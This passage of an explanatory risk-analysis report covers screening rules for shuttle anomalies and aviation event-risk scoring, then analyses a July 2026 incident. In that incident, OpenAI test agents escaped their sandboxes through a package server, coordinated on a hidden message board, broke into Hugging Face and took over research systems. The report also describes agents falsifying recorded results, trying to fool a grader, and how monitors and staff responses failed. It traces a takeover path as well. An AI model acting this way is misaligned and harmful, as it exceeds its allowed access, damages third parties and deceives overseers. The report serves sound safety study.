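The screening rules would probably have kept the O-rings on the list. In the first trial, the group could dismiss a failure in the systems it examined only if the design could tolerate it, there was no potential for common-cause failure, and other equipment was not in danger. The two O-rings were in the same joint and at the same temperature, so a single cause could have made both fail. In the second trial, the group tightened the rule to require actual redundancy, which the field joints lacked.

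Another rule addresses the reasoning behind both accidents. Participants may cite past flights to show that something can happen, but not to show that it cannot. Maggio and colleagues explain that the second use would tend to make deviations seem normal. The rule is cruder than statistical updating and discards information in cases like the 16,000 dents, though it would have discarded almost none from the four losses of ramp foam.

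A group can turn almost any anomaly into an imagined catastrophe by changing enough details, so the grading has to keep this in check. In the third trial, the screening rules removed 70% of the anomalies, and only 5% of the remaining items went on to risk modelling, compared with 20% in the earlier trials.

Part of that drop came from damage to the heat shield. After Columbia, NASA had introduced inspections and repairs in orbit, so the group now thought such damage much less likely to destroy a shuttle. Maggio and colleagues report that this started a discussion about how much credit to give a remedy that was not yet fully proven. For the time being, the group skipped the modelling but kept tracking the damage.

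## How aviation grades an event by the barriers that were left

Airlines and aviation regulators sort through large numbers of safety reports, usually without anything like the NRC's plant models. Two schemes help them pick out the events that came closest to an accident. An airline working group called Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) developed one around 2009, and the European Union adopted the other in 2020. Both grade an event by how bad the accident could have been and which barriers remained to prevent it.

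### The ARMS method

Many organisations use a conventional risk matrix, a grid with probability on one side and severity on the other. DSAC's *Guide classification du risque des comptes-rendus d'événements de sécurité* (2022), from the French civil aviation safety directorate, explains that such a matrix rates a hazard in general. As a first approximation, analysts can take the probability from how often events linked to the hazard occur, which in effect treats λ as the whole accident probability. Reports of the same kind therefore tend to get the same rating, however close each aircraft came to crashing.

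The ARMS method, known as Event Risk Classification, leaves λ out and asks two questions about a single event:

1. If the event had escalated into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been?
2. How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident?

The answers pick out a row and a column in a matrix. The table gives the working group's standard scores, which organisations can change.

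| Most credible accident | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: aircraft lost, or three or more deaths | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
| Major: one or two deaths, several serious injuries or major damage | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Chakib, 2021) defines the columns. "Effective" typically means that several good barriers remained. "Limited" means that the situation was abnormal and harder to manage, but a considerable safety margin remained. "Minimal" means that some barriers were in place but had little combined effect. "Not effective" means that the accident happened, or that only luck or exceptional skill prevented it.

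The assessor ignores barriers that had already failed, so the score, like the NRC's CCDP, depends on the remaining barriers. Unlike a CCDP, which concerns one end state, the score also includes the severity of the accident.

For the first question, assessors identify the most credible accident, which may be milder than the worst one imaginable. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, notes that this differs from a conventional matrix. DSAC advises assessors not to rule out an accident as unlikely at this stage, since the second question accounts for likelihood.

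### The European scheme

The European scheme follows the same principles but replaces the overall judgement of the barriers with a checklist. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (European Commission, 2020) requires scores to reflect an event's risk, not its actual outcome. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers the traditional labels "accident" and "serious incident" an unreliable guide to risk, according to *A New Way to Measure* (Werfelman, 2018).

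The assessor first chooses the type of accident the event could have become, such as a runway collision or a fire, and estimates how many people could have died. The accident type and this estimate together determine a severity letter. X stands for more than 100 possible deaths, S for 20 to 100, M for 2 to 19, I for a single death, and E for injuries only. An event that could not have led to an accident gets an A.

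The assessor then works through eight barriers in a fixed order. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* gives each one a weight, from 5 for the design of aircraft and equipment down to 1 for a late recovery. Each barrier gets one of six labels:

- stopped, if it prevented the accident
- remaining known or remaining assumed, if it still stood between the event and the accident
- failed known or failed assumed
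- not applicable

Only barriers marked "stopped" or "remaining" count toward the total weight. Barriers listed before the one that stopped the accident do not count, because they did not prevent it. The total, from 0 to 18, converts to a barrier score from 0 to 9, with every two points of weight adding one point to the score. A score of 0 means no barriers were left and the accident happened.

The letter and number together form the result, such as X1 or M4, which has a numerical equivalent. An X0, the worst possible accident, is worth 1,000,000, and each point of barrier score divides that by ten. A collision on the ground that injures people but could not have killed anyone is an E0, worth 1,000. A near-collision between two airliners can be an X1, worth 100,000, even if nobody is hurt.

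The results are also colour-coded, and Chakib suggests that an airline investigate red events immediately, consider investigating yellow ones and store green ones in its database.

### An outcome saved by luck

The two schemes treat luck differently. The ARMS method puts an event that only luck kept from becoming an accident in the same box as the accident, so a lucky escape from a catastrophic crash scores 2,500, the same as the crash.

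The European scheme gives a little credit for luck, because its seventh barrier, "protections", includes "intangible barriers or providence" and has a weight of 1. If providence alone saved a large airliner, the weights add up to 1 and the event is graded X1, with a tenth of the value the crash would have had. Pelchen-Medwed (2023), in *European Risk Classification Sheme*, a presentation for EASA, similarly says that the one barrier left in a serious incident is sometimes luck.

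A late recovery also has a weight of 1, so a pilot who swerves in time gets the same score as one who happens to miss. The shared score does little harm when an analyst is deciding which event to investigate first, because both are red when a large airliner is involved. It would be a mistake to treat the two events as equal when estimating p, because only the swerve is evidence about how well pilots recover. An analyst who wanted to learn about barriers from a database of these scores would need each barrier's label as well as the total.

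### Scoring a near-collision at Austin

On 4 February 2023, in dense fog at Austin-Bergstrom airport in Texas, a controller cleared a FedEx Boeing 767 to land and then cleared a Southwest Boeing 737 to take off from the same runway. The FedEx crew knew the 737 was due to leave ahead of them and had asked the controller to confirm their clearance to land. Just before landing, one of the FedEx pilots saw the 737 through the fog, and the crew broke off the landing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the aircraft had come within 200 feet of each other. There were 128 people on the 737 and three on the 767. The tower had no equipment for tracking aircraft on the ground, and the fog kept the controller from seeing the runway.

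Under the ARMS method, the most credible accident is a high-speed collision between two jets, which is catastrophic. The controller's plan had failed, and the only remaining barrier was the chance that a pilot would see the other aircraft in time. Most assessors would probably rate that barrier "minimal", which gives a score of 502. An assessor who thought that only luck or exceptional skill had let the pilot see the 737 would choose "not effective", which gives 2,500. Another might choose "limited", which gives 102, because breaking off a landing is a routine manoeuvre that crews practise. The highest of these scores is about 25 times the lowest.

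Under the European scheme, the severity is X, because a collision could have killed more than 100 people. The barrier score depends on which barrier stopped the event. The obvious choice is late recovery, but an assessor could instead credit "situational awareness and action", two places earlier in the list, because the crew were also watching for traffic they knew about. The last column of the table shows the result if that assessor also assumes, without knowing what equipment the tower had, that a warning system would have helped.

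| Barrier and weight | Late recovery stopped it | Awareness stopped it | Awareness stopped it, and a warning system remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Tactical planning (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Situational awareness and action (2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Warning systems (3) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
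| 6. Late recovery (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7. Protections, including luck (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8. Low energy (1) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Sum of weights | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Barrier score | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Result | X1, red | X2, red | X4, yellow |
| Numerical equivalent | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

All three columns include luck as a last barrier that had not failed, since the aircraft might have missed each other even if nobody had seen anything. Marking luck as failed would turn the X4 into an X3 but leave the X1 and the X2 unchanged, because each barrier score covers two points of weight.

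The X4 score is based on a factual error that a later investigation would correct. Such errors are likely in early scores. DSAC requires French organisations to submit an initial classification within 72 hours of learning of an event, then revise it as the analysis proceeds. The scheme also gives a barrier the same weight whether the assessor knows or only assumes that it remained. A full investigation would not settle the choice between X1 and X2, because that choice depends on how to classify the pilot's action rather than on any missing fact.

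American authorities have instead graded runway incursions from A to D largely by how close the aircraft came to each other. Stroeve, Som and colleagues (2016) report that of about a thousand incursions a year between 2008 and 2013, 0.6% were in category A and 0.6% in category B, or about a dozen a year in the two most severe categories. Assessors can agree on a distance more easily than on the strength of a barrier, but the distance depends heavily on timing. If the 737 had begun its take-off 20 seconds earlier, the event would have looked much milder, even though the controller would have made the same mistake in the same fog.

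### Why the scores are not probabilities

An X1 is worth a tenth of an X0, but this does not mean the Austin event had a 10% chance of ending in a collision. To estimate that chance, an analyst would need to know how often, over many repetitions of the same two clearances in the same fog, a crew would see the other aircraft in time, and how often the two aircraft would miss each other anyway. Both schemes are quick to use because neither requires this information.

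The two scales cannot both be probabilities, because they differ too widely. In the ARMS matrix, an event with effective barriers scores one-fiftieth as much as a catastrophic accident. In the European scheme, the safest event in the top row scores one-billionth as much as the accident. If the ARMS ratio were a probability, an airline that had 500 events with effective barriers in a year would expect ten catastrophic accidents.

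The European weights are structured like an event tree. Every two points of weight make the event ten times less serious, so adding weights works like multiplying failure probabilities. On this reading, a barrier with a weight of 1 would fail about one time in three, and a barrier with a weight of 5 about one time in 300. But the weights are the same for every airport and aircraft, whereas the NRC's analysts use failure probabilities for the particular plant.

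Multiplying is also correct only if the barriers fail independently, and the scheme makes no adjustment for common-cause failure. At Austin, the fog hid the runway from the controller and hid the two crews from each other. An assessor can mark the barriers the fog defeated as failed, but the remaining barriers keep their full weight even if the fog made them much less reliable.

### What a total can show

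The scores in both schemes are meant to be added up. ICAO says that a total shows an organisation whether the risk in its operation is rising or falling, and Chakib describes the sum as the "historic" amount of risk taken. Using totals this way is reasonable if the same people score events in the same way each year and the organisation allows for changes in the number of flights and in how readily staff report events.

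Analysts still cannot convert a total of ARMS scores into an accident rate the way Minarick and Kukielka converted precursor scores. Dividing the total by the number of flights does not give accidents per flight, because the scores combine severity with rough grades of barrier strength.

Adding up the scores also merges λ and p again. On the ARMS scale, ten events with effective barriers and a catastrophic potential outcome add up to 500, and one event with minimal barriers and the same potential outcome scores 502. An airline that tracks only the total could not tell frequent events from weak barriers, so it should also track the number of events and their average score.

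In the European scheme, a few judgements about the highest-scoring events can dominate the total. Scoring the Austin event as X2 instead of X1 would lower a year's total by 90,000, as much as removing 9,000 events scored X5.

### Whether assessors agree

In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, Karanikas and Kaspers found low to moderate agreement among ten accident investigators at a large European airline who assessed 12 real events. The investigators judged each event's worst outcome, most credible outcome and level of risk. Answering the first ARMS question requires the same judgement of the most credible outcome. In a separate exercise with 14 experienced pilots, the paper found that only four could be reliably used as experts. The study of investigators was small, but they were professionals judging the kind of event that the schemes are for.

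The wording of the European rules may add to the problem. The regulation specifies the "worst likely" accident, while its annex requires assessors to choose the "most likely" type. If an aircraft slides off a runway, the most likely accident might be a bent landing gear, and the worst likely one might be a fire.

ICAO defends the ARMS method as a standard way to score events so that organisations can set priorities. Because the event has already happened, nobody has to guess how likely it was, which removes a large source of subjectivity. ICAO accepts that judging the remaining barriers is still subjective, but considers the results good enough for decisions such as whether to investigate. Chakib considers the European scheme less prone to bias than ARMS because the European scheme prescribes how to determine both severity and probability.

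This defence is partly convincing. If one assessor is always harsher than another, both will still rank the events in the same order, and at Austin both defensible European scores were red. But the order can change when one assessor is harsher than the other on some events and more lenient on others. Assessors who follow a fixed checklist can also agree and still be wrong, because the checklist gives a late recovery the same weight whether the crew had ten seconds or one.

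Several bodies may also score the same event. National authorities must use the European scheme, but airlines can choose their own method. Pelchen-Medwed advises each country to agree on whose European score takes precedence.

ICAO notes that the ARMS working group no longer meets and that nobody has reviewed its method since 2010. The group designed the method only for aviation. It requires a model of the barriers in an organisation's own operation, so an AI developer would have to build one before using the method to score an incident.

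## OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI and a group of outside investigators have described the July 2026 incident in enough detail to identify the barriers involved. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents that should have been working alone found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had twice seen warning signs without stopping the agents. By the time the company began shutting them down on 19 July, the agents had also taken over some of OpenAI's research systems.

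In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on the whole sequence of events. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, focuses on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Two of its authors work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Agents stuck on their tasks

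The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, and the agent must use the flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

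Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. The agents needed to install software, so they could all fetch packages from one internal server that was connected to the internet. This server became the agents' main way out of their sandboxes.

The initiating event was an agent starting to act outside its limits, usually by probing the package server for a way around a problem. The earliest attempt to get online that OpenAI describes came on 8 May, during training. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not reach, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended that. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to get the server to fetch the files.

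In July the same thing happened on a much larger scale. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI, these 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

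Some of the tasks were probably impossible. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into using the specified flaw. Yet only 22% had not been solved by any model, perhaps because OpenAI's grader accepted a correct flag no matter how the agent had obtained it.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out what the flags were, and they could have scored full marks by submitting them. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they had found each flag. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI was not running.

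The two reports differ somewhat on why this led to Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. METR's AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour found that about 60% were mainly seeking information about the grader and about 30% were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. On either account, removing the impossible tasks would probably have lowered λ without changing the sandbox. OpenAI now also rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

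### More such behaviour as training went on

After the incident, OpenAI searched its models' written reasoning for earlier signs of the same behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they had no permission to use. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

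Training sometimes rewarded this. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely later.

The usual way of updating λ works only if the rate is constant. Here the rate was rising, so an average over all of training would understate the rate for the finished model.

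The barriers also affected λ. The research model was trained during the weeks when agents could already use the package server to exchange messages and get online. Agents could earn rewards for succeeding this way, so an early barrier failure may have made later initiating events more common. At Browns Ferry, by contrast, the fire affected the barriers.

### How many agents took part

From 7 July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the message board and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR does not give the exact number of agents, and OpenAI removed some figures about these runs from METR's report. The table shows how much the rates depend on the total number of agents.

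| Group | Number of agents | Share if 20,000 ran | Share if 90,000 ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the message board | About 1,200 | 6% | 1.3% |
| Joined the attack | About 700 | 3.5% | 0.8% |

The number of agents is also a crude measure of exposure. Some agents stopped early while others worked for days, and those that reasoned longer were more likely to misbehave. A rate per hour of agent activity, or per unit of compute, would be easier to apply to a test with shorter runs.

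Even the 1,200 may undercount the initiating events, because it excludes agents that probed the package server but never found the board. Neither report includes an estimate of how many such agents there were.

### The barriers by date

The table lists the main barriers in the order the agents or their warning signs reached them. "Bypassed" means the agents found a way around a barrier, and "ignored" means people saw a warning but let the runs continue.

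| Date | Barrier | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Limits on internet access | An agent tried to get online through the package server and could not | Held |
| 26 May | Limits on internet access | Agents got online through the server | Bypassed |
| Late May | Staff who noticed the behaviour | A team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access, but the runs continued | Ignored |
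| 27 June | Security alert | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network | Held |
| 27 June | On-call staff | They investigated and advised that the run did not need to stop | Ignored |
| 5–6 July | Shutdown and rebuild of the server | OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and erased the board | Held for about two days |
| 8 July | Rebuilt server | Agents got online again and set up a new board | Bypassed |
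| 9 July | Control on outbound connections | It refused an agent, which then got out through the server | Held, then bypassed |
| 7–19 July | Automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning | OpenAI was not running it on these tests | Absent |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face | Failed |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's access controls | Agents took over servers and copied private data | Bypassed |
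| 13 July | Hugging Face's detection and response | Hugging Face shut the agents out | Held, after the breach |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security alert | It flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Held |
| 19–29 July | Shutdown of the tests and the model | OpenAI stopped the runs and locked away the model | Held |

### Warnings that did not stop the runs

Detecting a problem and acting on it are separate barriers, and on 27 June only detection worked. Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board. By 5 July two groups within the company had seen the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response did not know about it or understand its significance. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs should have led to an earlier response.

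OpenAI's staff had four clear warnings, in late May and on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and they stopped the agents after two of them. This is weak evidence of how often staff act on warnings, because four cases are very few and they come from a search for missed signs after a serious incident. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

The internet limits were in effect a degraded barrier for about 40 days, from 26 May until OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July. Responders found the intrusion partly by luck, while restoring the server after heavy traffic from the agents crashed it late on 4 July. Agents that sent less traffic might have kept their access for longer.

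### A repair that lasted two days

On 5 July OpenAI took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early the next day, and the first few attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were online again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, only about three hours after the earliest run METR studied had started.

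OpenAI had closed the routes it found, but the agents could still use the server, and many still had tasks they could not solve. The repair at Davis-Besse after the 1977 event was similarly narrow. Technicians replaced the relay, but crews at other plants kept the same training.

On 9 July, an agent broke out of the inner part of its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. The outbound control refused the connection, but the agent then got out through the package server. An analyst who logged only the refusal would record a success. For estimating p, it is better to treat the whole episode as one demand that ended in failure.

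The server was also a common cause of failure. OpenAI had separated the agents from the internet and from one another, but both separations depended on this server, and the agents used it to defeat both. OpenAI now calls for overlapping controls that are independent of one another.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. Agents had also taken over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. Modal's own platform was not affected.

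The next day agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Some internal limits held. For example, one agent with a stolen credential tried to see more of the system, but Hugging Face's permissions blocked it.

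Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it noticed the attack through a system that uses language models to sort security signals. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that the response was slower than the company wanted.

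The attack had already weakened before Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, though it suspects that some outside process ended the runs. Unless someone identifies a safeguard that did this, the event should not count as a success for any barrier, just as a shuttle flight should not count as one because foam happened to miss the wing.

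### The last alert

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

The alert that led to the shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud systems and took control of the machine running their container. The alert and the shutdown both worked, but the agents moved fast enough that the delay mattered. A useful estimate of p for this barrier must specify how quickly staff need to act.

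By 20 July OpenAI had blocked the test completely and found the link to Hugging Face. By 23 July it reported shutting down everything that used the research model's family and locking away the weights, the numerical values that make up a model. It then found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### An accident and a near-miss

Whether this was a near-miss depends on the end state, as it did for Three Mile Island.

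| End state | What happened | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company's systems | They broke into Hugging Face's | Accident |
| Agents take over OpenAI's research systems | They gained administrator access to a research cluster | Accident |
| Agents tamper with the public models or software that Hugging Face distributes | Hugging Face found no evidence of this | Near-miss |
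| OpenAI lastingly loses control of the agents | OpenAI stopped them and secured the model | Near-miss |

The end state also affects which barriers count as successes. Hugging Face's response on 13 July came too late to prevent a break-in, so it was not a barrier to that end state. But it was one of the barriers that held against lasting loss of control, because it cut off the agents' access to outside computers.

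On 13 July an agent proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The change was never merged or released, but tampering with public software was a realistic possibility. Someone who looks only at the break-in would count it as an accident and might overlook the near-miss within it.

OpenAI calls the whole incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. That label does not settle how close the agents came to it.

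### One initiating event or 1,200

The agents on the message board could count as 1,200 initiating events or as one. The main argument for counting them as one is that they heavily influenced each other. The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent asked for help with a task it could not solve. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

On 11 July an agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another agent confirmed it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. METR counted 533 agents already active on the board at the time. It also examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work initiated by one coordinating agent.

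Many agents had stepped outside their limits before they encountered any other agents. They typically found the board because they were already probing the package server. Another group had started a smaller board about five hours before the main one, and agents had built others since May. A few agents read the board and refused to join the attack, which one of them called "clearly unethical."

It therefore seems best to treat the probing as many events and the attack on Hugging Face as one. Whichever one an analyst starts from, λ and p have to match. Suppose that 50,000 agents ran and that the result was one break-in. The raw counts then give:

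| | Each agent is an event | The group is one event |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events per agent run (λ) | 1,200 / 50,000 = 0.024 | 1 / 50,000 = 0.00002 |
| Chance that an event leads to a break-in (p) | 1 / 1,200 | 1 / 1 |
| Break-ins per agent run | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

Taking λ from the first column and p from the second would give 0.024 break-ins per run, which is 1,200 times too high.

The opposite mistake is to count the incident as 1,200 successes, which makes the barriers look far too reliable. OpenAI's shutdown stopped the remaining agents together, so the incident tested it once. Suppose an analyst wants the chance that an escape ends in lasting loss of control, and starts with the beta(1, 9) prior from the earlier examples, whose mean is 0.1. Counting one success lowers the mean to 1/11, or about 0.09, while counting 1,200 lowers it to 1/1,210, or about 0.0008. Using the second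 figure for the next group of linked agents would make the barriers look 110 times as reliable as a single success can justify.

Agents can also be partly linked. Statisticians often handle this by converting a sample into an equivalent number of independent cases:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of agents and r is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for agents that always do the same thing. 1,200 agents are equivalent to about 92 independent cases if r is 0.01, and about 10 if r is 0.1. Neither report estimates r, but the sudden rush into the attack suggests that it was high for that decision. It was probably lower for the first step outside the limits.

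Even agents that never exchanged a message would not be fully independent, because nearly all of them ran on the same model. Similarly, the operators at Davis-Besse had all learned the same mistaken rule. The incident is therefore strong evidence about other runs of that research model under similar conditions, and weaker evidence about models with different training.

### What the investigators could not check

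The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what staff saw in late May, how they handled the alert of 27 June and what happened on 19 July, which are the events that matter most for judging the human barriers.

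The investigators also had no access to the main research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. So they could not put it back in a similar situation to see how often it would misbehave, which would have been the most direct way to estimate λ.

The available records were fairly complete by the end. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check suggested that these covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack, and OpenAI then brought the total to about 1,300. To test the larger set, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six others.

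But nearly all of these transcripts came from agents that had used the board. Similarly, before Challenger's last flight, managers compared temperatures only for the launches with damaged seals. Without records from the many thousands of agents that did not use the board, the investigators could not work out what made the 1,200 different. OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks and reasoning time provide some of the missing information.

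The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, often running to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, do most of the reading. It made mistakes, including leaving a lot of data out of an early chart, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had. The count of 700 attackers depends on its classifications, so it is probably less reliable than the count of 1,200 board users, which comes largely from a text search.

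In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the recorded results of their own actions. METR saw only small, obvious tests of this, but more skilful alterations would have been harder to find.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report before publication. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from the removals it points out. It took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It acknowledges that, while drafting, it kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

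## How close the Hugging Face incident came to catastrophe

How close the July 2026 incident came to catastrophe depends on how often the same incident, with the same safeguards broken or missing, would end in catastrophe. OpenAI and one of the outside investigators have published judgements of how serious the incident was, but neither is an estimate of that frequency.

### Halfway to takeover, or an outlier

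Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident for METR, gave a personal view after the report came out. Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating AI models were known for six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. In the earlier cases, a single agent typically edited the tests it had to pass or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days, broke into another company and looked for ways to falsify the record.

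In the path Cotra describes, agents first set up a hidden operation on an AI company's computers. They then draw in newer and more capable models, weaken the monitoring and gradually gain control of the company's AI development. Meanwhile, governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems. In August, Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within six months.

The 50% describes how far AI systems have moved along this path in ability and ambition, not the probability that the July incident would have ended in a takeover. Suppose the worst fire in a warehouse burns a single shelf one year and half the building the next. Fires have come halfway to destroying the warehouse, but the chance that the second fire would have burned the rest depends on the sprinklers and the fire brigade. Cotra could be right about the path even if the July agents had only 1 chance in 100,000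 of escaping control for good. Cotra's account suggests that their chance was fairly low, because they were trying to fool an automated grader and made little effort to hide from people.

In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, Cotra says the incident might be the clearest warning shot we ever get. That is also a judgement about the future, since agents that hid better could come closer to catastrophe and leave less evidence of it.

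OpenAI calls the incident a warning shot too, but also describes it as an "outlier scenario". OpenAI says the incident combined impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own tasks. The two labels are compatible because "outlier" refers to how often such events start, while "warning shot" refers mainly to how badly they could end.

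The evidence that the combination was rare is weak. Three unrelated conditions that each arise 1 time in 10 would coincide 1 time in 1,000, but these conditions were related. Agents with impossible tasks had a reason to keep going, and those that kept going were more likely to find the message board. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The full combination led to a major break-in only once, but OpenAI's timeline lists agents reaching the internet without permission in May, June and July.

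### The safeguards that were not running

OpenAI did not apply all the safeguards from its public products to these tests. To estimate what difference they would have made, it has since built a test that measures how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI found that this rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the production system prompt, which contains its standing instructions, and the production harness, the software that connects it to its tools. These settings act mainly on λ, because they make agents less likely to step outside their limits.

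Making each agent 100 times less likely to misbehave would not make an incident like this 100 times rarer. If 50,000 agents ran and 1,200 used the message board, a rate 100 times lower would still give 12 such agents. If agents acted independently, the chance that none would misbehave would be about 6 in a million, so at least one would almost certainly have started probing. Whether a dozen agents could have found one another and broken into Hugging Face is much harder to say, because a smaller group has fewer discoveries to share.

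OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and they may have used a different model from the one that did most of the damage. OpenAI cut off access to that model in July, and METR says it was told that even the company's own researchers could not query it.

The production filters would have blocked much of the test, so a developer that wants to measure a model's full ability will always have to run some tests with fewer safeguards. In those tests the remaining barriers have to be strong enough on their own.

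OpenAI's other claim concerns p. Its monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI says that if the version in use by late August had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents got online just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face early on 11 July. A page just over a day before the breach would therefore have reached staff about two days after the agents got out.

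This result probably overstates how well the monitors would have performed. During its investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned about the incident to improve the monitors' recall (the share of such behaviour that they catch), so the test used an incident that had helped to improve them. A monitor that paged staff about everything would also have passed, so a monitor's value depends on how many false alarms it raises.

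An alert prevents harm only if staff then stop the agents. On 27 June staff investigated an alert and let the run continue. Suppose the monitor alerts staff in 95% of serious cases and they stop the agents in half of those. The monitor and staff together then fail in 1 − 0.95 × 0.5, or about 53%, of serious cases. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If that rule led staff to stop the agents after 90% of these alerts instead of 50%, the combined failure rate would fall to about 15%. Under these assumptions, improving the response would prevent many more failures than improving the monitor.

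The agents' openness about their reasoning also helped the monitors. METR found that the agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, although a grader with the full transcript could have read both. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed changed the logs its monitors see, while METR found falsified results in the transcripts it received. They may be describing different logs. Either way, a failure rate for the monitors measured on agents that wrote down their plans openly would be too low for agents that did not.

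### July's system and the repaired one

The production settings and reasoning monitors were not in place during the July incident, so an estimate of how close it came to catastrophe has to leave them out. The estimate should describe the system as it was at the time and treat every missing barrier as failed. Repairs made afterward belong in a separate calculation, the forecast of the next incident. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations mixed the two calculations when it gave reactors credit for repairs made after their near-misses.

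| Safeguard | Mainly affects | How close July came | Forecast for the repaired system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production instructions and harness | λ | Not relevant, since the event had already started | Credit in tests that use them |
| Training agents to stop at broken tasks | λ | Not relevant | Credit if it works in new models |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | p | No credit | Credit, reduced for hindsight and slow responses |
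| New network isolation | p | No credit | Credit once determined attempts to break it have failed |

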